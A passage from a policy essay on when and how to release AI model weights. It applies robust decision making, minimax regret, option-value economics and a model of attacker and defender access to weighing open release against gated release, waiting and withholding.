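Two futures are obviously too few. RAND's method, robust decision making, uses hundreds or thousands, and its main purpose is to find out where a policy fails. Lempert and Popper describe it as running the usual analysis backward, because it starts with a proposed policy instead of a prediction. It has four steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. They don't have to agree on how the uncertain things will turn out.
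2. Analysts run a computer model of the policy many times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate the runs in which the policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Everyone looks for changes that would prevent those failures, weighs what the changes would cost, and tests the revised policy in the same way.

RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California that had drawn up a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120. The failures came mainly from a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on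 imported water than the agency had expected. Without all three, the plan did reasonably well.

The analysts then added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand had grown too large. This alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted the checks along with more water recycling and storage, which together cut the failures to 25. RAND reports that the plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. RAND is describing its own method, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants people who disagree about how soon AGI will come to agree on a release policy.

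A toy version of this search, applied to gated release, could vary the test's miss rate and the harm that a dangerous model does once it is public. The table below gives the regret of gated release in the fast future. Gated release fails if this regret is more than 10, because holding would then have a smaller maximum regret.

| Harm if a dangerous model is public | Miss rate 1% | 4% | 13% | 25% | 40% |
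|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5 | 8 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| 200 | 2 | 8 | 27 | 50 | 80 |
| 600 | 6 | 24 | 80 | 150 | 240 |

The gate fails in 9 of the 20 cases. That count depends on which cases are in the grid, and smaller harms and better tests would have lowered it, so it should not be read as a 45% chance of failure. The same caution applies to RAND's 120 failures out of 200. The boundary between success and failure is more useful than the count. The gate fails when the harm multiplied by the miss rate is more than 10, the benefit of publishing a harmless model. The false-alarm rate hardly matters for this comparison, because even a test that blocked half of all harmless models would add only 5 to the regret in the slow future.

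Sceptics and believers could both use this boundary. A test that misses 4% of dangerous models is not good enough if the harm from a published model could reach 600, but a test that misses 40% is good enough if the harm can't exceed 20. They may still disagree about which row applies to a particular model, but they can investigate what that model can do without first agreeing on when AGI will come.

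### Deciding in advance when to change policy

Dutch researchers developed a related method, adaptive pathways, for flood and water policy. New national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced the government to update plans that relied on the old ones, and it wanted plans that depended less on any particular scenario. Planners first identify the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its goals, which they call its tipping point. They use scenarios only after that, to estimate when those conditions might arise. They work out which policy could follow which, choose signposts to monitor, and set a trigger for each change early enough to leave time to carry it out.

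A pathway for weights might use minimax regret and keep the other numbers the same. Publishing without a gate is then best while the possible harm is below 2, because false alarms would lose more value than the gate could save. The gate is best from 2 up to 75. Above 75, the developer should hold the weights or find a better test. A test that missed only 5% of dangerous models would raise that tipping point from 75 to 200.

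Such a plan doesn't need an agreed date. A believer may expect the possible harm to pass 75 next year, while a sceptic expects this in 2060 or never. Both can sign the plan because they disagree only about when, if ever, its triggers will be met. The sceptic would expect the stricter steps to go unused.

They would still have to agree on how to measure harm, and a model's possible harm is much harder to measure than a river's water level. The signposts would have to be tests of what models can do, or records of attacks and accidents. A signpost could also give a false alarm, or a true one too late.

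Acting too late is a bigger problem with weights than with water, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas the Californian agency could respond to a dry decade by buying or recycling more water. Planners therefore have to set the trigger for withholding weights below the level of harm they want to avoid. The margin must be large enough to cover surprises about models already published, and its size depends partly on how fast planners expect progress to be.

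### Policies that are better under every belief

In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a way for a government to judge policies without deciding whose beliefs are right. Their main example is a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that it contains natural down, and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they can settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner has to replace it for $50. Each expects to gain $35, so both want to bet. But the $100 only moves from one to the other, so together they end up $50 poorer whoever is right.

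Under the belief-neutral criterion, one policy is better than another only if it gives higher total expected welfare under every reasonable belief. Reasonable beliefs include everyone's beliefs and every weighted average of them. By this test, the bet is worse than not betting.

The test does not rank any of the three policies in the release example. If the sceptic puts p at 1% and the believer puts it at 60%, every value in between counts as a reasonable belief. Releasing now beats the gate only when p is below 3.7%, and beats holding only when p is below 14.3%. The gate beats holding only when p is below 50%. All three thresholds lie between 1% and 60%, so which policy in each pair is better depends on which reasonable value of p is used.

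Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge this limit with a variation on the bet, in which Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and destroying a poisonous pillow benefits the public. The bet is then good for society under Bob's beliefs but bad under Joe's. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) says the ranking is incomplete because it requires agreement under every plausible belief. The paper instead studies how a planner should choose a belief when everyone's beliefs may be wrong.

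The belief-neutral criterion becomes more useful as beliefs converge. If the believer's estimate fell from 60% to 45%, the gate would beat holding under every belief in the range, and the government could rule out holding even though the believer and the sceptic would still disagree widely.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) raises a different problem, which is that people can agree on a policy for contradictory reasons. Its example is a poor country considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring some convenience without changing that way of life. Everyone supports the bridge, but each group thinks the other is wrong about both the bridge's effects and what would be good for the country. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and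 argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, because the citizens' reasons conflict.

The same thing could happen with weights. The sceptic in the example puts p at 1%, accepts the payoffs for releasing now of +10 in the slow future and −60 in the fast one, and expects to gain 9.3. Suppose a believer who puts p at 60% thinks that publishing would do slightly more harm than good in the slow future (−5) but would prevent a takeover in the fast one (+20). This believer expects to gain 10, so both want to publish. But someone who averaged their probabilities and their payoffs would put p at 30.5%, with payoffs of +2.5 and −20, and would favour holding the weights because they would expect to lose about 4.4 by publishing.

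A regulator should therefore ask people why they support a release policy as well as whether they do. Agreement reached for opposing reasons is also fragile, since evidence that AGI is coming soon would turn the sceptic against release and make the believer keener on it. The compromise on gated release is different because neither side thinks it is the best policy. The sceptic would rather release the weights at once and the believer would rather hold them back, but each accepts a small loss to avoid a larger one. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide together, and says that a unanimous decision can be legitimate on democratic grounds even when the preferences behind it differ. A negotiated release policy could be legitimate in that sense, but the negotiation would not show that the policy was correct.

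### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

These methods appeal most to people who think that any number for p is baseless. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability must come from either a record of similar past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds of a hand. AI risk has neither, so they regard estimates of it as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They want policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions prove wrong.

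The payoffs, like p, are personal judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits people lose when a policy restricts access. The −60 in the table has no better basis than p. Minimax regret removes p from the calculation but makes the result depend more on the −60.

Choosing which scenarios to consider is also a judgement. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Adding more scenarios may not help much. If a regulator were setting only one thing, such as the length of a delay, then under fairly general conditions the two most demanding scenarios would determine the choice, however many others were listed.

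For example, someone worried about concentrated power might add a future in which a few companies abuse their exclusive control of the best models. Suppose holding scores −40 there and releasing now scores 0. The gate scores −8, because it wrongly blocks a fifth of harmless models. The largest regret from holding rises from 10 to 40, and the gate remains the minimax regret choice until its miss rate reaches two in three, instead of one in six. Adding this future makes a very poor test look acceptable, even though nobody has said how likely the future is.

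*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) offers a compromise between including a future and leaving it out. The planner gives each future a number for how fully it belongs on the list, then multiplies the regret in that future by that number. In the original two-future example, releasing now becomes the best choice if the slow future counts fully and the fast one counts for less than 1/30, while holding becomes the best choice if the fast future counts fully and the slow one counts for less than 4/5. Sceptics and believers would probably argue about these numbers just as they argue about p.

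A regulator who refuses to name a probability may also be acting on one without noticing. With the payoffs in the table, holding has a higher expected value than using the gate only if p is above 50%. Minimax regret can even lead to a choice that no set of probabilities could justify, as Anderson and Zachary show in a case with three options and three futures.

RAND's work on terrorism insurance suggests that these methods are better used to find out which assumptions matter most. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the answer depended mostly on the chance of a very large attack and on how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would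 pay these owners nothing, but under almost any other assumption the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

In the release example, the numbers to examine this way are the miss rate and the harm a published model could do. Evaluators can gather evidence on the miss rate by running a test on models they know to be dangerous. The harm is harder to estimate because the worst of it would come from models that don't exist yet.

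### Uses in AI policy

Researchers have begun to recommend these methods for AI, mostly in general terms. Mengesha (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. He recommends robust decision making for thinking about this but does not run such an analysis. He proposes a public scenario registry, where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

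Mengesha thinks a registry could work mainly because people who disagree about probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to given evidence. He also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they wanted to cooperate. If AI developers behave the same way, vague release thresholds will make each less willing to hold back.

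Other proposals are less specific. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends rules for public agencies that would remain sound across several possible paths for AI up to 2030. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) examines what a regulator can do without knowing whether an industry can learn about its technology, how fast, or what it will learn. A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them. None of these works is about publishing weights, and no published analysis seems to apply robust decision making, adaptive pathways or minimax regret to a weight release.

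The language of regret, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" list, has spread further than the calculations. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are mainly concerned with AI that automates AI research. They set five conditions for a low-regret policy:

- It targets only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
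- It is cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

They recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, write guidelines that include if-then commitments. Under these commitments, a certain level of capability or risk would trigger a safeguard or a decision about release.

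All five conditions limit a policy's downsides, but none requires a minimum level of protection. In the release example, they limit regret in the slow future but not in the fast future. Gated release, with a regret of 2 in the slow future, might well meet them. A gate with a miss rate of 50% might too, even though its regret in the fast future would be 30.

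## The value of waiting when a release cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who waits keeps the option to decide later. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value this option.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered activities that may permanently destroy a natural environment. People who leave a wilderness alone can still build on it later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such activities to some extent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk, a result known as the irreversibility effect.

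The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. If people can learn more while they wait, how much delay gains is an empirical question.

### Waiting one period

In the invented release decision, publishing at once scores +10 in the slow future and −60 in the fast one, and holding the weights forever scores 0 in both. Suppose the developer instead waits for one period, after which everyone knows which future has arrived. In the slow future it then publishes, but the delay has cost 2, so it scores 8. In the fast future it never publishes and scores 0. If p is the probability of the fast future, the expected values are:

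- release now: 10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p
- wait, then decide: 8(1 − p) + 0p = 8 − 8p

Waiting is better when 62p is more than 2, which means when p is above 2/62, or about 3.2%.

A developer that considered only publishing now or never publishing would publish whenever p was below 14.3%. If p were between 3.2% and 14.3%, publishing would be the mistake Henry described. At 10%, for example, publishing now is worth 3, never publishing is worth 0, and waiting is worth 7.2.

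Most of that 7.2 comes from learning. A developer that waited, learned nothing and published anyway would expect only 1.2, less than the 3 it would expect from publishing at once. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two ways economists measure the value of waiting. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once the decision has been postponed, here 7.2 − 1.2 = 6. The option value used in investment theory is what the developer gains from being able to postpone, here 7.2 − 3 = 4.2.

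Waiting looks like a very good compromise if one period is enough to settle how soon AGI will come, but forecasters differ on that question by decades. Under that assumption, a sceptic who puts p at 1% loses 1.38 by waiting instead of publishing now. A believer who puts it at 60% loses nothing, because waiting does as well as holding in the fast future and better in the slow one.

### When the wait teaches less

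Suppose waiting only sometimes reveals what will happen, and otherwise leaves everyone as uncertain as before. The developer then publishes the weights or holds them back, whichever has the higher expected value.

| Chance that the wait reveals the future | Waiting beats releasing now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 13.3% |
| 0% | 14.3% |

In the last row, waiting is just another name for never publishing.

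How much people can learn by waiting depends on when they expect AGI. A year or two is long enough to test a forecast that AI will outdo the best human researchers in 2027, but it can't do much to test a forecast of 2060. People who expect AGI soon should therefore expect to learn from a wait, and to change their minds if nothing dramatic happens. Sceptics have less reason to think that a quiet year will settle anything, though they may welcome a wait because it could persuade others that AGI is further off.

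The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay helps only if people will decide with better information later or if the action itself will become more beneficial. Publishing might become more beneficial if defenders used the delay to fix vulnerable software, even if nobody learned anything about AGI.

### A rival that does not wait

Let s be the chance that a rival publishes an equal model during the wait, with the same harm in the fast future. The expected value of waiting falls to 8(1 − p) − 60sp, and waiting beats releasing now only if

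p > 2 / (62 − 60s)

With no rival, this is 3.2%, as before. It rises to 6.3% if s is 0.5 and to 25% if s is 0.9. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting is never better, because the developer loses the benefits of releasing earlier and prevents nothing.

This formula assumes that waiting loses 2 in the slow future whether or not the rival publishes. That may be accurate for a developer that loses its users to the rival, but the public loses less because it can use the rival's model. If that model brought the same benefits and harm, the developer's wait would matter to the public only when the rival didn't publish. The threshold would then stay at 3.2% for any s below 1, but at s = 0.9 the public's expected gains and losses from the wait would be a tenth as large.

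When a developer argues that it must publish because rivals will, a regulator should ask how much the developer would lose by waiting, and how much everyone else would. The argument is much stronger if the rival's model is as dangerous but less useful, for instance because its licence is more restrictive.

The length of the wait matters too. If rivals are a few months behind, s is close to 1 for a wait of a year and much lower for a wait of a month. But a developer learns less in a month than in a year, so any wait long enough to be informative may also be long enough for a rival to catch up.

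### When withholding is also hard to undo

The argument for waiting assumes that publishing is permanent but a decision to withhold can be reversed. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. The forum post treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an effect would fade by itself and how much of it people could undo.

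Some effects of withholding weights are also hard to reverse. A few companies might use a year without competition from open models to become too dominant to dislodge. Small firms and university groups that would have built on the weights might close or move to other work. Volunteers who maintain widely used software might never fix flaws that an open model would have helped them find.

These losses make waiting less attractive. If waiting loses w in the slow future and still reveals everything, it is better than releasing now when p is above w/(w + 60). With a loss of 5, the threshold is 7.7%. If delay entrenched a few companies and the loss were 40, the threshold would be 40%, and many people who worry about AGI would want to publish immediately.

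The harm from publishing may also fade. A published model that can find software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders fix those flaws, at least in systems that receive updates. Instructions for making a pathogen don't become obsolete in the same way. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for biological capabilities than for hacking, even if both would do equal damage in the first year after release.

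Another difficulty is that people may learn some things only from a release. A developer can see how customers use a hosted model, but not what people would do with the weights. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, studies a case in which society learns about a technology's harms only by adopting it. Delaying adoption then postpones both the harms and the knowledge of them. Developers could release the weights of weaker models first and study what people do with them, though a stronger model may be dangerous in ways the weaker ones were not.

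Uncertainty about the rules can also reduce innovation. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a legal change threatened to extend product liability. A regulator that tells developers to wait, without saying for how long or for what, might discourage them from making models they could publish.

The irreversibility effect also does not hold in every case. Its standard proof covers all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish one model. Decisions about how much to allow are more complicated. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for benefits later. A country that urgently needs models it can run itself might fit that description.

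### Regulating a technology whose harm is unknown

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology when

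yearly gain from adopting > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens

The best policy is to adopt a new technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming, and if it comes, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

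A better technology should spread more slowly, both because its potential damage grows along with its capability and because, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, a better technology should instead spread faster.

Publishing weights is a cruder choice than the one they model, because a downloaded model is available to every sector at once and cannot be recalled from any of them. If we make both changes to their equation and keep their other numbers for the slower-growing technology, the best publication date is about 45 years away. But if a disaster would take only two years to arrive on average, the best date is about 12 years away, because the absence of a disaster becomes reassuring much sooner.

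The dates mean little, since Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for these numbers. The more useful result is that someone who expects the danger to appear soon, if it exists at all, should relax sooner when it doesn't. Someone who wants restrictions because they expect AGI in two years will have less reason to want them ten years from now if AGI still hasn't arrived.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might increase the danger or help people learn. They also leave out measures that could prevent misuse, which would favour faster adoption. For firms that ignore harm to others, they propose taxes on use and temporary bans in the riskiest sectors. A regulator could impose these on a hosted service but would struggle to enforce them on people running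 downloaded copies, so it would have to act mainly before the weights are published.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo drop the assumption that everyone learns the same things. In their model, a developer decides how far to take a technology and can't undo what it has done. The developer learns privately about the dangers as it goes, and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, and wants the policy with the best guaranteed result.

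The answer is a fixed fee followed by a hard limit. Up to the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so the fee gives it no reason to stop early or carry on, and it will stop if it gets bad enough news. The limit protects against a situation called weak optimism, in which the developer is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would want to stop. Without a limit, the worst case is a developer that grows steadily more confident because no disaster has happened yet. In some examples, the resulting harm has no upper bound.

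A quiet year is evidence of safety, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue, but a developer with money at stake may go ahead on weaker evidence than the public would accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore change the limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change. For weights, this could mean letting developers publish freely up to a certain level of capability, and raising that level only when a regulator has its own evidence that doing so is safe.

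Their result only partly applies to releasing model weights. They consider one developer, whereas anyone who downloads a model can develop it beyond the limit without paying a fee or even being known to the regulator. A rival in another country can also ignore the limit. The limit also depends on how likely the technology is to be harmful. Their regulator and developer agree on that at the start, but sceptics and believers do not, so they would argue about where to set the limit.

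### Preparing to decide later

Waiting is of little use unless someone is able to learn from it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to develop that ability. They assume that transformative AI within ten years is a real possibility, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that it will eventually need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and higher pay for expert staff.

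If AI progress stalls, most of this will have been unnecessary, but taxpayers will have paid most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense. A sceptic might dispute their estimate of the benefits or doubt that ten years is realistic, but would lose much less than under a ban on publication.

Their advice on weights concerns theft. A company whose weights are secure can delay releasing a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, but the delay achieves nothing if a foreign government or a criminal group already has a copy. Publishing the weights also removes the option to delay, because anyone can then get a copy.

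Even so, two people who accept the essay could disagree about publication. Winter and Bullock promise that their measures will barely burden AI companies, but a compulsory delay would seriously burden a company whose business depends on open models. One reader could call such a delay premature regulation, and another could reply that publishing a dangerous model removes the option that governments are preparing to use.

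An if-then commitment might satisfy both readers, and Winter and Bullock generally favour such rules. But they warn against writing rigid triggers into law, and would rather let an agency update the definition of which models are covered. A vetoed Californian bill, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

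Winter and Bullock answer four objections, two of which concern the misuse of power. Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and a government may use its control of AI against its opponents. In response, Winter and Bullock propose oversight by elected politicians and deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. The worry also applies to weights, because a government that could delay any release could protect favoured companies from open competitors.

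### Pausing once the model exists

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone or cure ageing. He counts only the interests of people already alive. In his models, waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the risk quickly enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime, about 170,000 a day.

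In his simplest model, long waits make sense only when safety work is neither very slow nor very fast. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50%, his formula gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | About 4 years |
| 90% | Under 2 years |

At 1% a year, too many people would die waiting for too little improvement. At 90%, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept.

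These numbers don't apply directly to weights. Withholding weights gives up far fewer benefits than withholding the technology, because a hosted model can still help to develop medicines. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, whose interests would probably favour more caution about extinction risk. Both points make a long delay in publishing weights easier to justify than a long delay in launching superintelligence.

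His point about when to pause is more useful. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system has been built, when researchers can examine the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The equivalent for weights is a pause between training and publication, when evaluators can study the finished model and nobody outside the developer has a copy.

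Bostrom also shows that if tests can reveal how risky a system is, people should choose a rule instead of a launch date. Under this rule, the developer launches early if the tests keep going well and waits longer if they don't. In his model, the chance that a system fails a test equals its true risk of catastrophe. Such tests can identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

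He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But when he wrote the paper, he thought any lead was only a few months.

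A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The same can happen in the release example. After one wait, publishing is worth 8 in the slow future instead of 10. If a second wait would lower that value by another 2 and is again expected to reveal everything, waiting is better than publishing whenever p is above 3.2%, the same threshold as before. The same reasoning can justify five waits in a row, by which time publishing is worth nothing.

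To keep a wait from being renewed forever, a developer or regulator could say at the start what evidence it is waiting for, who will collect it, and on what date the weights will be published if the evidence doesn't appear. People who expect AGI soon may find a fixed date hard to accept, since AGI could arrive the following month. But if one wait has taught people nothing, they should expect to learn less from the next, and sceptics have little reason to agree to a first wait if the other side can keep renewing it.

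## Whom withholding delays, and whether defenders can be given a head start

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about AGI, provided that defenders use the time to prepare. But withholding a model delays both defenders and attackers, often by different amounts. An intelligence agency might steal a withheld model or get similar help from a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software will probably go without.

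*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Nobody has measured most of the model's inputs, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to publish, but it is a good guide to which inputs matter.

### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

Commey starts with a developer that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the means to look for a substitute, meaning another model or route to about the same capability. They can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or download a foreign model. Opportunists have few resources and become a threat mainly when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. The defenders are scattered software maintainers, companies and public bodies.

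The developer has four options:

- controlled access, which keeps the model on the developer's servers or limits it to approved users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model at once and everyone can download it after a set time
- safeguarded open weights, which means publishing at once with default safeguards, such as trained refusals
- minimally restricted open weights, which means publishing at once with few safeguards or none

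Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but that the safeguards still deter many opportunists. The safeguards also hinder some legitimate defensive work.

If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. Each group's rate of success is constant, so a group that has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than one that has just begun. A rate of s per year means an average wait of 1/s years, and the rates of separate routes to a substitute add. Commey's main example uses illustrative rates, not estimates, of 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

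### When withholding gives attackers an advantage

Under these assumptions, withholding leaves adversaries with more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey measures access as the share of future time in which a group has the capability, with later years counting for less. In the main example, the share is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders.

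Publication therefore makes the most difference to whoever would have waited longest for a substitute. The chance that a group with rate r still has no substitute after T years is e^(−rT). In the main example, the chance of still having no substitute after a year without publication is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

This argument supports open weights but doesn't settle the matter. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so publication gives them nearly all of it. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. If an adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 2 per year and a defender at 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the adversary, publication adds slightly more to the adversary's expected capability after a year, even though the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast. The developer also can't recall the weights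 after publishing them.

In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that there may be a threshold for how quickly adversaries find substitutes, below which withholding is better and above which publishing is. The threshold is lower if many independent defenders accomplish more than a few selected ones. There is no threshold if opportunists would do enough damage or the permanent loss is large enough, because withholding is then better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. There is also none if openness has large enough other benefits, because publishing is then better even if adversaries never find a substitute.

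If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights does not reduce that state's capability. The developer then has to weigh the benefits of publication, including help to defenders, against damage by opportunists and any permanent loss. Pointing out that China already has an equivalent model is therefore a good reply to someone who wants to keep the model from China, but not to someone who is worried about opportunists such as teenagers.

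### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window looks like an obvious compromise. But receiving a model protects nobody. Defenders have to find the weaknesses, write and test the fixes, and get them installed. They have an exclusive head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If m is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years, then

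chance of a head start = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first part, m/(m + s), is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The rest is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), adversaries need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts a year. The first part is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989, so the chance that the window works is their product, 11.0%. A longer window would hardly help, since even an unlimited one would raise the chance only to 11.1%.

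With the rates in Commey's main example, m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about 13. If defenders get a six-month window, the probability that they finish before the public release and before an adversary finds a substitute is 0.725 × 0.822, or about 60%. In slightly more than half of the failures, an adversary finds a substitute first. In the rest, the public release comes before either side has finished.

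| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to a substitute | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 2½ months | 13 months | 6 months | 80% |

Deploying protection twice as fast raises the chance from 60% to 80%, while doubling the window raises it only to 70%. Paying people to test and install fixes may therefore be a better use of effort than arguing for a longer delay, and sceptics have less reason to object to it.

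The formula treats deployment as a single event, but some organisations will install a fix in a day and others never will. Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and a list of protected systems, rather than to a date alone, because the date can arrive before systems are protected.

### Comparing the four policies

Commey scores each of the four policies by taking its benefits and subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for losses that result from being unable to recall the weights. In the main example, a window of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, followed by immediate release with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted release (−1.955). Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation covered only windows of up to two years and the best one was close to that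 limit.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, including the rates, the damage that opportunists do and the benefits of openness, and worked out the best policy at 2,048 points spread across the chosen ranges. Commey repeated this with every range narrower, and again with every range wider.

| Policy | Share of points where it is best, main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
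| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points and minimally restricted release at 0.5%.

The 43.6% depends on which cases the analyst includes, as do the failure counts from RAND's method, so it is not the chance that safeguarded open weights are the best policy. Going from the narrowest ranges to the widest raised the share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3% without any new facts. Some of the winning margins are also tiny. The window was best at 642 points, but at 118 of them it won by less than 0.01.

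Within the main ranges, controlled access was best at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunists' damage and at 38.2% in the highest. Controlled access's share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness rose. It fell less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, as adversaries found substitutes faster. So in Commey's results, whom withholding delays often matters less than how many casual attackers a release would create and how much good openness does.

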